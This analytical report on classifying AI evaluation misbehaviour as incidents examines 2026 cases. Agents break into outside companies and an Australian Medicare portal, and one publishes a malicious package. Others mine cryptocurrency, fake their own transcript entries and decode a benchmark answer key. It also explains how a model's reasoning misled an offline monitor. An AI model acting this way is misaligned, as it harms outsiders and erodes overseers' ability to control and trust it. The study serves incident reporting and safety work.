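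The researchers said they had warned the maintainers before anyone could merge the flawed code. The university's ethics board had treated the project as exempt from its rules on human research. In April 2021, as the dispute became public, a senior maintainer, Greg Kroah-Hartman, barred contributions from the university and began removing its earlier patches for review. The researchers apologised and withdrew their paper, which a leading security conference had accepted.

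The researchers defended the study by saying they were examining a process, not people, and that no user ever received the flawed code. The maintainers objected that the process consisted of people, who had spent unpaid time on reviews under false pretences. They also had to recheck years of honest contributions from the same university. The study had a real purpose, and asking each reviewer in advance would have spoiled the study. But the researchers could have asked the project's leaders, who could have agreed to a trial without telling the reviewers when it would happen. Companies test their own staff this way with fake phishing emails.

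In both the AISI case and the Linux study, volunteer maintainers who had agreed only to consider honest contributions received harmful code submitted under a false pretence. The Minnesota researchers are more to blame because they intended this and AISI did not, but the maintainers' consent was missing in both cases. The comparison also suggests that good research cannot replace the consent of the people it uses. Marius Hobbhahn, who heads Apollo Research, called AISI's experiment "good science and reasonable practice" in Scientific American, while faulting its lack of dedicated monitoring. Even if he is right about the science, the maintainer had not agreed to take part.

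### What consent leaves out

Damage to a tester may not be counted as an incident because the tester agreed to the test. OpenAI agreed to run hacking evaluations on its own infrastructure, and its agents then took over and crashed a package server that its staff relied on. If OpenAI's consent covered everything the agents did to it, the crash would be only a finding, and there would be no incident until an outsider was affected. If it covered only the approved tasks, the crash itself would be an incident, much earlier. OpenAI decides both what it agreed to and how to label the result, so it could later claim to have agreed to more than it did.

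AISI's runs contain a milder example. XenoSpectrum reports that Mythos 5 repeatedly tried to guess the evaluation computer's password in six of the runs that Anthropic examined, but AISI says that no agent attacked its systems. The computer may have been part of the agent's own workspace. An outsider could judge this more easily if AISI had recorded beforehand which parts of the computer the agent could use.

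Penetration testers set the scope of a test in writing before it begins. An evaluator could do the same by listing the systems that a model may attack, the outside services it may use and the kinds of contact it may have with people. Damage to the evaluator's own systems would then count as an incident if it went beyond that list, and the evaluator couldn't change the list afterwards.

Consent is also no guide to how dangerous a test was. Two organisations could agree to run a model with no monitoring and an open internet connection, and if it happened to contact nobody else, everyone affected would have consented. Whether such a close call counts as a near miss is a separate question. The consent test applies only once somebody has been affected, so it can't replace the controls that stop an evaluation from affecting outsiders.

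## Were real accounts, money or infrastructure touched?

The reach test counts misbehaviour in an evaluation as an incident if the model touched a real account, real money or real infrastructure, meaning working computers, networks and services that somebody depends on. It relies on records such as login logs. Because the tester's computers and the server both keep logs, it is usually easier to find out whether a model logged in to a particular server than to find out what each affected person had agreed to, as the consent test requires. People may also disagree afterwards about what was agreed.

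The reach test also avoids arguments about what the model meant to do. Bouke (2026), in *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents*, audited 22 incidents and treated any action aimed at a resource outside the approved set as out of scope "regardless of intent". Other questions were harder to settle. A second reader, working separately, agreed with the first coding in 77% of cases on whether the agent had stopped, but in only 55% on whether it could have finished its task within its limits. The second reader didn't recheck whether the agent had affected anything outside its approved set, so there is no comparable figure for reach.

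Logs are useful only if someone reads them, and some can be falsified. Some of OpenAI's agents faked entries in their own transcripts during the Hugging Face episode, so the most useful records are those an agent can't write to, such as a firewall's.

### Grades of reach

As with the consent test, a plain yes or no would turn almost every online evaluation into an incident. Four grades are more informative:

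- Public contact: the model reads pages or files that are open to anyone, or uses a public service in the ordinary way.
- Unauthorised access: the model uses someone else's login, or a security weakness, to get to something the owner has not opened to it.
- Copying or alteration: the model takes non-public data, or writes, changes or deletes something on the system.
- Loss or disruption: the model spends money or computing time it had no permission to spend, or stops a service from working.

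The grades measure how far the model got, not how dangerous the event was. A model that copies a list of file names from an old statistics website has gone a grade further than one that logs in to a hospital's control system and leaves at once, though most people would worry more about the hospital. Reach can also grow after the model has finished. A software package that a model published during an Anthropic evaluation later ran on 15 real systems.

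For accounts, the important question is who owns the login. OpenAI's agents were allowed to use the shared download login that OpenAI had given them, but using the credentials that Hugging Face users had exposed was unauthorised access. An account that a model opens under a false name, as Mythos 5 did on GitHub, is harder to classify. Nobody loses control of an existing account, but the platform now has an account registered to a person who doesn't exist.

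Money is simpler to judge, because a payment leaves somebody with less of it. An evaluator can give a model a budget, as Anthropic did in Project Vend, where a Claude model ran a small shop with willing customers. Ordinary sales in that shop moved real money but were not incidents. Charging a stranger's bank card would have been one, even for a small sum. Using computing time also spends money, since cloud companies charge for it.

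Infrastructure ranges from a single web server to a cloud provider's whole network. Ownership matters here too. When a model damages a tester's own working system, the tester can at least see the loss, estimate its cost and decide whether to run the test again. An outsider whose server a model has entered may not even know there was a test.

### The benchmark answer key

In March 2026 Anthropic reported an odd result from BrowseComp, OpenAI's test of how well models find obscure facts on the web. According to *Claude Opus 4.6 Outsmarts AI Benchmark by Decrypting Answer Key*, an entry in the OECD's AI Incidents Monitor, Opus 4.6 detected that it was in an evaluation, identified the benchmark and decoded the encrypted answer key.

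The answer key was part of a public benchmark, so the model didn't need anyone's login or enter any private system. Its reach was limited to public contact.

The harm was a slightly inflated score. In corrections to the model's system card, Anthropic called answers reached through leaks of this general kind "unintended solutions". After improving its detection, the company found three more in its best single-agent run, marked them wrong and lowered the score from 83.97% to 83.73%. It also found eleven in a run that used several agents. When Anthropic blocked the leaks and repeated those eleven problems, the model still got eight right.

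The OECD's monitor labelled the event a hazard, explaining that nobody had suffered harm but that AI systems might get round controls in real-world settings. Yet its entry lists reputational harm and includes the general public among those affected.

### ROME and the mining of cryptocurrency

ROME, a model from the Chinese technology company Alibaba, writes software and carries out other multi-step computer tasks. Its technical paper, *Let It Flow* (2025), confirms reports that the model used its operator's own machines to mine cryptocurrency during training.

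The team learned of the problem from Alibaba Cloud's firewall, not from its training results. Early one morning, the firewall flagged a burst of violations from the training servers, including attempts to reach internal systems and traffic that looked like cryptocurrency mining. The team first treated this as a "conventional security incident", perhaps an outside break-in or a badly configured network. But the violations recurred across training runs. When the team compared the firewall's timestamps with its training records, it found that the suspicious traffic coincided with episodes in which the agent was using tools and running code.

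The agent diverted graphics processors, the expensive chips used to train models, from training to cryptocurrency mining. In another case it opened an unauthorised connection to an outside address. The agent was not prompted to do either, and neither was necessary for its task.

The agent was using hardware the team had set aside for training, so the known loss fell on the operator. The team reported higher operating costs and "clear legal and reputational exposure", but gave no figure. The team later grouped the behaviour under "general-security issues" and wrote new training data to discourage it.

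On the grades above, ROME's mining caused a loss to the tester's own assets. The crash of OpenAI's package server is a stronger case of damage to the tester, because the ROME team reported no outage. The mining could still be an incident under the OECD's definition, which covers an operator's own financial losses.

ROME also shows how easily an event can be left out of incident records. The account appears in the training data section of a paper about a new model. Bouke's audit covers events from January 2025 to September 2026, but ROME is not among its 22 incidents.

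### Meta and Gemini: real companies in Irregular's tests

Irregular, a company that tests the hacking abilities of AI models for their developers, ran the evaluations in which a Meta model and a Google model entered outside systems.

Meta disclosed its case on 5 August 2026. *Meta AI model hacks outside company during security test* (Hamit, 2026) reports that a mistake in Irregular's setup gave the model internet access, and that the model then exploited a weakness in another company's online service. Meta learned of this only from Irregular, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Meta Joins OpenAI and Anthropic in Reporting AI Exploit Incident*, and promised a full retrospective once it had the facts.

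Meta named neither the model nor the company. Techlusive's *After OpenAI and Anthropic, Meta confirms AI model exploited vulnerability* (2026) relayed a report by The Information that the model was Muse Spark 1.1 and had altered part of the company's internal environment. Meta had confirmed neither detail, although Bouke's audit also lists the model as Muse Spark. The incident is therefore confirmed only as unauthorised access. Neither Meta nor Irregular estimated the cost to the company.

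Meta's spokesperson compared the event to incidents that other developers had recently disclosed. Irregular stressed that it "did not involve a sandbox escape or a sophisticated cyber action". That matters for how capable the model was and how the isolation failed, but not for reach, because the model still entered another company's service.

The Gemini case happened in May 2026 and became public in August. According to Bouke, Gemini got into the systems of three companies and stopped each time once it recognised that the target was real. Bouke attributes the access to an open internet connection, an exposed credential and a target that coincided with a real system. The Straits Times' *OpenAI sorry for Australia hack, wants to rebuild trust* also reports that Gemini used login credentials. In an OpenAI evaluation that Irregular also ran, the fictional target happened to have the same name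 as a real website, and the model attacked the website.

Gemini's decision to stop is good evidence about the model, since other models carried on in similar situations. But Gemini stopped only after it had gained access, so there are still three intrusions under the reach test. Bouke codes the model both as having stopped and as having had an effect outside its approved scope. Bouke's account mentions no copying or damage, so unauthorised access is the best-supported grade. It also gives no cost to the companies. Irregular used the word "incidents" in the title of its own report on the events.

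### The Medicare statistics portal

On 18 June 2026 (early on 19 June in Australia), an OpenAI agent broke into the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, an Australian website where researchers can look up spending totals for the public health insurance scheme.

The access happened "during internal training and evaluation", according to OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026). IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026) reported that the model was experimental, lacked the full safeguards of OpenAI's public products and was never meant for release. It had been asked to research government spending per person on medicines for skin conditions in Victorian communities, according to Anews' *OpenAI apologizes to Australia over unauthorized AI access to government websites* (2026). OpenAI uses such questions to train its models to find and interpret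 public statistics.

Bouke classes the event as an evaluation, but OpenAI's description fits training at least as well. Either way, the assignment measured research skill and nobody was checking whether the model would break in, so it was not a safety evaluation. It wasn't internal use either, in the ordinary sense of staff using a model for their own work.

When the agent had trouble getting the figures, it found a way into the non-public part of the service. According to IT-Online, it ran commands, retrieved internal files, credentials and aggregate statistics, and wrote files to the server. The server belonged to Services Australia, the government agency that runs Medicare. OpenAI's review found no evidence that the agent had opened anyone's medical records. The event reaches the grade of copying or alteration because the agent took data and wrote to the server.

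OpenAI discovered the breach while reviewing billions of old training and evaluation runs after the attack on Hugging Face. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the sequence of events from emails and text messages tabled in parliament:

| Date (Australian time) | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal between about 4 and 5 a.m. |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the event internally |
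| 10 September | OpenAI emails an inbox that Services Australia keeps for security tips from the public |
| 11 September | Staff notice the email almost 36 hours later, in a daily check of the inbox |
| 15 September | Services Australia confirms the vulnerability |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office and the national cyber security bodies have heard of it, nine days after the email |

Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the breach on 24 September. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that he called it "obviously unacceptable", while his deputy, Richard Marles, described the access as "unauthorised" and its impact as "relatively minor". OpenAI called it "a new kind of cyber incident" and apologised for how it handled the response.

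No official has published the breach's total cost. Much of it was staff time, since the breach led to a government taskforce and a forensic investigation with help from the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's cyber intelligence agency. The minister responsible for the portal also asked for its data to be moved to a better-protected platform.

The case weakens the claim that reach is easy to check. OpenAI said in an email on 10 September that its review had found no evidence that the model had accessed credentials, but in a statement on 28 September it listed credentials among the things the model had retrieved. The discrepancy doesn't affect whether the event counts as an incident, but it matters to Services Australia, because stolen credentials might give access to other systems.

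Descriptions of what happened at three other agencies also changed. Marles said on 24 September that the agents' contact with them appeared "entirely normal", with only public information involved. OpenAI's later account, as IT-Online relays it, was more complicated:

- At the New South Wales Bureau of Crime Statistics and Research, a model used a public crime-mapping tool, which supplies credentials to every visitor's browser. The system returned settings, website metadata, and operational jobs and logs.
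- At the Victorian Department of Health, agents found an exposed access key and used it to retrieve settings and aggregate survey results.
- At the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, agents downloaded statistics that appear to have been public. They also tried to get past access controls and failed.

OpenAI reported that the agents saw no individual crime or medical records at any of the three.

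### Two thresholds, five cases

A low threshold would treat any contact with a real system as an incident, while a higher one would require unauthorised access.

| Case | Highest confirmed grade | Any contact | Unauthorised access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 and the answer key | Public contact | Incident | Finding |
| ROME | Loss, to the operator | Incident | Incident only if the operator's own machines count |
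| Meta's model | Unauthorised access | Incident | Incident |
| Gemini | Unauthorised access | Incident | Incident |
| Medicare portal | Copying or alteration | Incident | Incident |

A rule that counts any contact with real systems makes all five events incidents, so it can't separate a model that read a published file from one that broke into a government server. It would also cover every model that looks something up online during a test. Its one advantage is that anyone with the network logs can apply it.

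The higher threshold separates the benchmark case from the three intrusions into outside systems, and the responsible bodies made much the same distinction. The OECD's monitor classed the answer-key case as a hazard, while the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1633*, its record of the UK AI Security Institute's July case, links to a separate incident record for Meta's model. But the word "unauthorised" brings back part of the consent test, because an evaluator has to know what the owner allowed. OpenAI said it was unclear whether the Victorian health data should have been accessible, since that depended on the access policies of the agency that holds it. Logs can show that an agent used the key, but not whether the agency allowed it.

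One answer is to ask whether the agent got past a technical barrier. That works for the Medicare portal, where Albanese said the agent had found a way around blocks, but it works badly for an exposed key, because a careless owner may have left no barrier.

Bouke instead asks whether the agent had an effect outside what its operator had approved. The two standards can give different results. Bouke's list includes an internal test in which agents shared material through public file-hosting services. A hosting service that accepts uploads from anyone has lost nothing, so this was probably public contact, but the agents had gone beyond their operator's limits. OpenAI's wording reflected both standards. Its written statement said the models had accessed Australian websites in ways they were "not authorised to", while its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, used the phrase "not directed to" in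 parliament. The websites' owners care mostly about authorisation, but a developer trying to fix its model also needs to know where the model departed from its instructions.

As with containment, a broad threshold suits a developer's internal records, and a narrower one suits reports to outside authorities. For this question, the narrower threshold is unauthorised access to someone else's system. Developers can also treat serious losses on their own machines as incidents.

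### Harm to people when no asset is involved

Setting the threshold at unauthorised access makes another weakness worse. A model can hurt someone without touching anything the person owns. Suppose Opus 4 had sent its blackmail threat to a real engineer from an email account that the evaluator had given it. Sending an email is an ordinary use of a public service, so the event would be classed as public contact and the threat would count only as a finding, though the engineer would consider it an incident.

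The GPT-4 test involving a gig worker is a milder example. The model lied to the worker but did not enter his accounts or take his money, so the grades do not cover the lie.

Incident 1633, the entry for the UK AI Security Institute's July case, lists software developers, open-source maintainers and GitHub users as harmed, but also notes that no resulting real-world harm was identified. The fake GitHub accounts and the malicious code can count under the reach test, but Demir's lost time and self-doubt cannot.

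The same gap can leave out privacy harms. Bouke lists a training case, disclosed in September 2026, in which agents posted user images to public hosting sites. Agents could do that without breaking into anything, and the hosting sites would have no reason to complain, but the people whose images were posted might.

An evaluator could cover these cases by recording contact with people separately from contact with systems. They would note whether the model contacted anyone outside the test, whether it deceived or threatened them, and whether it exposed anything about them. Most of this is already in the transcripts, but someone would still have to judge how much a particular lie mattered.

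## Does it matter that the setting was declared a test?

To apply the containment, consent and reach tests, someone has to find out what a model did to systems and people outside the evaluation. The declared-test criterion depends instead on how people had described the setting: if it was a declared test, misbehaviour in it is only a finding. But a setting can be a declared test in four different senses:

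- The organisation running it regards it as a test.
- The evaluator has told the model that it is in a test.
- The outsiders affected know that a test is taking place.
- The evaluator designed the test to bring out the behaviour in question.

One evaluation can be a test in some of these senses and not in others, as two of Anthropic's cases show.

| Sense | Opus 4 blackmail test | Hacking evaluations disclosed in 2026 |
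|---|---|---|
| Anthropic regarded it as a test | Yes | Yes |
| Anthropic told the model | No | Yes, but it also told the model that there was no internet access, which was false |
| The outsiders affected knew | There were none | No |
| The test was meant to bring out the behaviour | Yes | Yes for attacks on mock targets, no for attacks on strangers |

### Anthropic's four incidents

Two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, Anthropic began checking its own hacking evaluations for anything similar. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, describes a review of 141,006 runs in which Claude could have had internet access. Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations on the first day of the review. By the next day it had identified three incidents, involving six runs and three organisations. In September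 it disclosed a fourth incident, bringing the total to seven runs.

All seven were capture-the-flag exercises in environments built by Irregular, which also ran the Meta and Gemini tests. Anthropic's prompts set no limits on where the models could look for the hidden data. The models could reach the open internet because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular.

| Model | Runs | Effect on outsiders | How it ended |
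|---|---|---|---|
| Early version of Opus 4.6 | 1 | Took administrator access to a third party's machine, changed its settings and read one person's personal information | The model used up its budget for the task |
| Opus 4.7 | 4 | Broke into a real company, took login credentials and reached several hundred rows of production data | In the run Anthropic studied most closely, the company's system stopped responding |
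| Mythos 5 | 1 | Published a harmful software package that ran on 15 real systems, then entered a security company's database | The session timed out |
| Internal research model | 1 | Scanned about 9,000 targets and got into one company's application | The model stopped after deciding that the target was real |

The company that Opus 4.7 attacked had almost the same name as the fictional target. In all four runs the model eventually recognised that the company was real, but this never led it to stop. In two of the runs it reasoned that the company must be part of the exercise.

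Mythos 5 published its package on PyPI, the public registry from which most people install Python software. Early in the run it noted that doing this on the real internet would be an attack, "NOT okay, and surely not the intended solution". It then went back to believing it was in a simulation, partly because the computers' clocks showed 2026, which it took for a staged date. It spent most of the session trying to open the account it needed, and at one point looked for money to pay for a phone number. PyPI's security systems removed the package within an hour. Anthropic later said it believed all 15 affected systems belonged to security companies that install new packages to check them for malware.

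The internal research model lost its assigned target partway through the task because the environment was set to shut the machine down after 24 hours. It tested whether the internet was real and concluded that it was inside a complete replica. It then attacked machines it took to be targets for other competitors. When it later recognised the name of a real company, it declared the company out of scope and stopped.

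The early version of Opus 4.6 had accidentally made its target unreachable. It recognised that the task was impossible and tried to abandon it, but the command to quit failed because of a fault in Anthropic's evaluation software. The model tried to give up seven more times during the run in which it broke into the third party's machine.

Anthropic sent notices to Irregular and the three organisations on 27 July. When it published its account three days later, it had reached two of the organisations, neither of which had noticed the intrusion, and was still trying to reach the third.

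The AI agents that searched the transcripts for the July review missed a batch from runs that also had internet access. Anthropic found the batch, and with it the January Opus 4.6 incident, in August while gathering material for METR. It then searched about 481 million transcripts. An automated filter picked out 9.2 million for Claude to review, and Claude found the same four incidents and no others "of similar or worse severity", which doesn't rule out milder ones. By September Anthropic had notified everyone affected.

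METR agreed to investigate the four incidents for an initial eight weeks, with an option to extend. The agreement gives METR access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and to employees, who may share confidential information. METR has since published two other pieces on Anthropic. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from that risk report and called their review "relatively lightweight". The other, a 5 November report on how Anthropic uses AI in its own research, was separate from the investigation of the hacking incidents, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Most public information about the four incidents therefore comes from Anthropic, although the company has released the Mythos 5 transcript for others to examine.

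### The argument that the test failed, not the models

In July, Anthropic considered the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". The harness is the software that runs the model through a test. An operational failure is a mistake by the people who build or run the evaluation, while an alignment failure is a fault in how the model behaves, such as using methods its developer would not accept.

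Anthropic argued that its models had believed, "arguably reasonably", that the systems they found were simulated, because they had been told so in the prompt. Hacking exercises often include realistic details, so such details aren't clear evidence that a target is real. The task was to attack a system, and Anthropic saw no sign that any model had pursued a goal of its own. Unlike OpenAI's agents, the models had gone through a connection that people had left open. Anthropic also pointed out that the newest of the three models had stopped once it realised its target was real.

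Anthropic conceded that there was no perfectly sharp line between the two kinds of failure. It also said that Mythos 5's efforts to publish the package "fall short of ideal behavior" whatever the model believed about its environment. It thought a human participant who had to go to such lengths would probably have realised that this was no longer just an exercise.

### What a false belief changes

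Suppose a stagehand gives an actor a loaded gun and tells him it is a prop. If the actor fires it and wounds a colleague, the shooting is poor evidence that he would knowingly shoot someone, but the wound is no less serious.

The same reasoning applies to a model that believed it was in a simulation, but only if it was really convinced and had good reason to be. If it ignored plain evidence, the attack shows it was careless. If it would have attacked anyway, the belief doesn't explain the attack.

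Anthropic tested these possibilities and published the results on 9 September. It mainly reran a model from a chosen point in the transcript, with the evidence changed, to see whether the model acted differently. It also paused the transcripts and asked the models questions.

Opus 4.7 had wrongly thought it had permission. When Anthropic asked the model whether its target was a real company, it said yes 89% of the time, but 75% of the time it also said it was authorised to be there. The model acted against the site in 69% of reruns without proof that the business had existed for years, and in 67% with it. Adding a notice that access was not permitted cut the rate to 23%, and in most of those cases the model only read pages or data. A message from the operator prohibiting access cut the rate to zero.

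These results suggest that Opus 4.7 follows prohibitions it encounters but doesn't check for them. Only 1.5% of reruns included any question about who owned the site or whether the model had permission. That is a fault, since the company shouldn't have needed to post a notice to keep the model out, but it is different from being willing to attack against orders.

The case of Mythos 5 is more troubling. Anthropic showed separate copies of the model each piece of output from the original run in isolation, and the copies classified 79% of the pieces as coming from real systems. During the run, the model had clearly labelled only 1% that way. The model could identify evidence that the systems were real, but mostly failed to do so once it was pursuing a plan.

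Just before the model committed to publishing the package, Anthropic then strengthened the signs that the setting was real. The share of reruns in which the model said the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it still went ahead about 45% of the time, roughly as often as before. If it had gone ahead because it believed it was in a simulation, weakening that belief should have clearly changed how often it did so.

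Mythos 5 stopped using its original route to publication when the researchers inserted a plain statement that the host was live on the public internet, but in 22% of reruns it still looked for a simulated way to publish the package. The evidence therefore shows that the model would accept a substantial risk of harming strangers, which Anthropic calls recklessness, but not that it would attack a target it was certain was real.

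The internal research model looked best in July because it had stopped by itself. But when Anthropic reran it from the moment it recognised the real company, it stopped within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. Anthropic thinks the original outcome may have been lucky, although a model with a small chance of stopping at each step might still stop eventually in a long run. In another experiment, when the researchers told the model that it could end an impossible task without penalty, it gave up every time within four turns of losing its target. Being able to quit without penalty might therefore have prevented the attack.

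These figures are limited because AI graders classified most of the answers and the reruns began partway through transcripts in which a model had sometimes already misbehaved. Anthropic is more confident in the comparisons between conditions than in any single percentage.

These experiments change nothing for the organisations that the models attacked. Anthropic considered the Opus 4.7 case the most serious of the first three in its impact, but it was most worried about the behaviour of Mythos 5. It is least concerned about the fourth model, which had tried to quit, yet that model read someone's personal information about seven months before Anthropic found out. Ranking the incidents by harm would give a different order from ranking them by what they show about the models.

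The OECD's monitor focused on the harm. The AI-generated summary in *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026) calls the events incidents, and the published reason is that a malfunction directly caused unauthorised access. The monitor mentions the misconfigured test environments as the cause but does not treat the test setting as an excuse.

### How Anthropic changed its view

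By 31 August Anthropic was attributing the incidents to a failure of operational security and to two alignment issues: motivated reasoning and a willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task. On 9 September it withdrew its July claim about the models' beliefs. It now thought their reasoning had been biased towards concluding that the internet was simulated, and that it should not have made such strong claims "based solely on what Claude said it believed".

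The UK AI Security Institute has independent evidence for this revision. It found a similar pattern of motivated reasoning when it examined Mythos 5's attack on open-source developers. The evaluators in that case had deliberately given the model internet access, so a false statement about the connection can't be the whole explanation.

Anthropic may also have presented its earlier position to lawmakers. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by the blogger thezvi, relays a complaint from Nathan Calvin, a critic of the company's policy work, that Anthropic had told Congress the incidents were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration, rather than evidence of misaligned goals", and had later walked this back. The quoted words don't entirely contradict the September assessment, because Anthropic still reports no sign of goals beyond the assigned task. But a model can be badly aligned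 without having a hidden goal.

Some outside experts put more weight on the people and organisations in charge than on the models. In *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* (Chan, 2026), Kok Tin Gan, who runs a cybersecurity firm, said that people who give an AI a goal and let it decide how to get there should not be surprised when it goes outside the intended scope. In *Anthropic says its Claude models hacked three real companies during internal testing* (Nolan, 2026), security researcher Charlie Eriksen welcomed Anthropic's quick disclosure but was concerned that nobody seemed to be monitoring the tests in real time. He also asked who is ultimately responsible when an autonomous agent causes harm.

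The law firm Lowenstein Sandler warned against drawing too narrow a lesson from Anthropic's description of the events as operational failure. Whether the cause lies in the test software, the contractor's setup or the model, companies that use AI agents still need to know if an agent could cause harm when a boundary turns out not to exist, and if anyone would notice in time. The firm also noted that some victims learned of the intrusions only when Anthropic told them, months after the earliest activity, and that the company that had caused the harm held the main evidence.

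There is good evidence that both kinds of failure were necessary for the incidents. Anthropic believes they would not have happened if the environments had been isolated as planned. But some models were less likely than others to exploit the same opening. When Anthropic placed other models at the point where Mythos 5 had committed to its plan, Opus 5 declined to continue in every rerun and Mythos 5.1 in about 85%, compared with about 23% for Mythos 5. However, Opus 5 almost always went ahead when placed at the point where the internal research model began attacking its neighbours. The reruns covered only a single step, so they are a rough guide to what these models would have done over a whole run.

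Operational and alignment failures are also harder to separate than they sound, because people decide how to train models. Anthropic trained two versions of Mythos 5, one of them with a small set of exercises designed to teach the model appropriate boundaries, such as accepting that a task is impossible. It released the version without the exercises, which employees found more usable, although that version had done slightly worse on alignment evaluations. Anthropic now calls leaving out the exercises a mistake and thinks it probably contributed to the model's unusually poor behaviour.

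### Telling the model that it is in a test

Evaluators have a practical reason to tell a model that a hacking exercise is a simulation, since a model with safety training may refuse to attack a system that appears real. But the model may then treat everything it encounters as simulated, including real systems that nobody meant to include in the exercise.

Training may make this worse. Anthropic trains its models in many simulated environments, and it suspects that this makes them more likely to conclude that they are in a simulation when they are unsure. In one training task, Mythos 5 used a colleague's payment card to buy a ticket because it reasoned that it was in a sandbox anyway. It was right about the sandbox, but the same reasoning would be harmful in a real office.

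A model's claim to be in a simulation can also mislead the systems that monitor it. Anthropic reviewed the Mythos 5 run with one of its offline monitors, which uses an AI model to check transcripts after the fact. The monitor flagged about 1% of the model's actions, because the model's written reasoning led the monitor to classify the activity as permitted. When Anthropic removed the reasoning and left the actions and their results, the monitor flagged about 50%.

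Anthropic now asks outside evaluators who test its pre-release models with reduced cyber safeguards to phrase boundaries as instructions. A prompt should tell the model not to access the internet, rather than telling it that there is no internet access, as earlier prompts did. If someone configures the network wrongly, the instruction still applies, but the old statement becomes false and may mislead the model. The prompt should also list the permitted targets and actions.

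Wording alone won't be enough to keep a model within the scope of its task. In one experiment, Anthropic reminded Mythos 5 that only the systems named in its task were in scope. The model stopped immediately in 90% of reruns when the reminder was the last thing it had read, but in only 40% when the reminder came three turns earlier.

### The test label as a shield

If an organisation could make any misbehaviour a finding rather than an incident by regarding the run as a test, it could exempt itself from incident rules at will. Almost any use of an unfinished model has an element of testing. A company could describe a limited release to early customers as an evaluation, or let an agent manage its accounts for a month and call that a trial. OpenAI described the setting of the Medicare breach as "internal training and evaluation", which covers most of what a developer does with a model before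 release.

Calling something an incident is not the same as assigning blame. Supporters of the criterion could argue, perhaps rightly, that a developer who runs a test in good faith is less to blame than one who releases a dangerous product, but the test can still produce an incident. A crash during a training flight is still an accident, and investigators want to hear about it for the same reasons as any other crash.

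Tests can also be more dangerous to outsiders than ordinary use when a released product's protections are switched off. Anthropic found that the cyber classifiers on one of its released models would have blocked all three of the incidents it studied in depth. The instructions described an attack, which alone would have triggered the classifiers, so evaluators could hardly leave them on during a hacking test. Switching them off in a sealed environment is therefore reasonable, but the developer should be expected to take more care to protect anyone outside it.

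A narrow exemption for elicited behaviour, such as California's, is harder to abuse than a broad one. To use it, a developer has to explain what behaviour the test was meant to elicit, and a regulator can check that explanation against the prompts, scoring rules and design notes from before the run.

Anthropic's follow-up tests in September are a clear example of what such a rule should protect. The company built a simulated hacking exercise that could be solved only by going outside the permitted scope, and used an automated auditor that tried to bring out misbehaviour. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action, such as deceiving a person or breaking into a third party's system, in 82% of runs. Opus 5 did so in 31% and Mythos 5.1 in 33%. The people and systems were all simulated, so these results are findings rather than incidents.

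The models in those runs acted harmfully only after concluding, correctly, that at least part of the setting was fake, so it is hard to know what they would do in a real environment. That is a reason to be careful with the percentages, but not to classify the runs differently.

A developer can stretch even a narrow exemption by describing the behaviour broadly, and this problem has already come up in the dispute over the Hugging Face break-in. Described precisely, a capture-the-flag exercise is designed to bring out an attack on one mock company, not hacking in general.

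The Mythos 5 case shows that a precise description may not be enough either. Anthropic considers it plausible, but isn't sure, that publishing a harmful package was an intended solution to Irregular's challenge. If it was, the test was designed to bring out almost exactly what the model did, and the package still ran on 15 strangers' systems. An exemption for elicited behaviour therefore also needs to require that the effects fell only on simulated parties or on the organisation that set up the test. California's exemption comes close to this, because it covers only deception aimed at the developer.

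A developer would find it much harder to stretch the requirement that the affected outsiders knew about the test, because the developer would have to show that it had told them. But outsiders can know about a test without agreeing to it. A company warned that a model may attack its server tomorrow can take precautions, but it hasn't given permission, so the attack would still be an incident under the consent test.

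## How should blocked or intercepted actions be counted?

Suppose a model under test tries to break into a stranger's server and a firewall drops the connection. Nothing has left the sandbox, affected an outsider or touched a real account, so the attempt counts as a finding rather than an incident under the containment, consent and reach tests. The same is true under the declared-test criterion if the run was a declared test. Often nobody records the attempt. Two models that try to get out equally often can therefore have very different incident records, depending on the defences around them.

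### The near-harm rule

The AI Incident Database has a rule for some blocked or intercepted actions because it records near harm as well as harm. Atherton and McGregor define near harm as a chain of events that an AI system helped create and that could easily have caused harm if an external factor hadn't prevented it. That factor must be independent of the system, so a built-in safeguard that works as designed doesn't count.

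In their examples, an event is near harm if a robot behaves dangerously until a nearby worker cuts the power, but usually not if the robot detects its own abnormal movement and shuts down. The first robot caused no harm only because somebody happened to be near the switch, while the second will probably shut itself down the next time too.

Three endings from the 2026 cases show how the rule works in practice.

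In the UK AI Security Institute's evaluation, a maintainer with no connection to the model or the test rejected Mythos 5's malicious code. Under the rule, this blocked attempt counts as near harm, much like the case of the worker at the switch.

PyPI's security systems took down the package that Mythos 5 had published. Even if no person was involved in the removal, these defences count as independent because they aren't part of the AI system. If PyPI had removed the package before anyone installed it, the event would have been near harm. But the package had already run on 15 systems, so the removal only limited what happened, and an editor could record an incident without relying on the near-harm rule.

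**When a model stops itself**, the case most resembles the robot that shuts down, so it usually isn't near harm. Anthropic's internal research model and Gemini both stopped after recognising a real company, but they had already got in, and actual unauthorised access is enough for an incident record. Editors would probably leave out a case where a model recognised a real target and stopped before getting in.

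The words "as designed" are hard to apply to a model that stops itself. In Anthropic's reruns, the research model rarely stopped promptly. If a robot's automatic shutdown worked that rarely, most people would call a successful shutdown luck. But an editor with a report of only one run can't know the rate, and would probably assume the model stopped as designed.

It is also unclear who counts as independent, because Atherton and McGregor define an AI system broadly enough to include human operators and organisational workflows. A staff member assigned to watch an evaluation and stop it if necessary looks like a safeguard, while a colleague who happens to notice strange traffic looks more like the worker at the switch.

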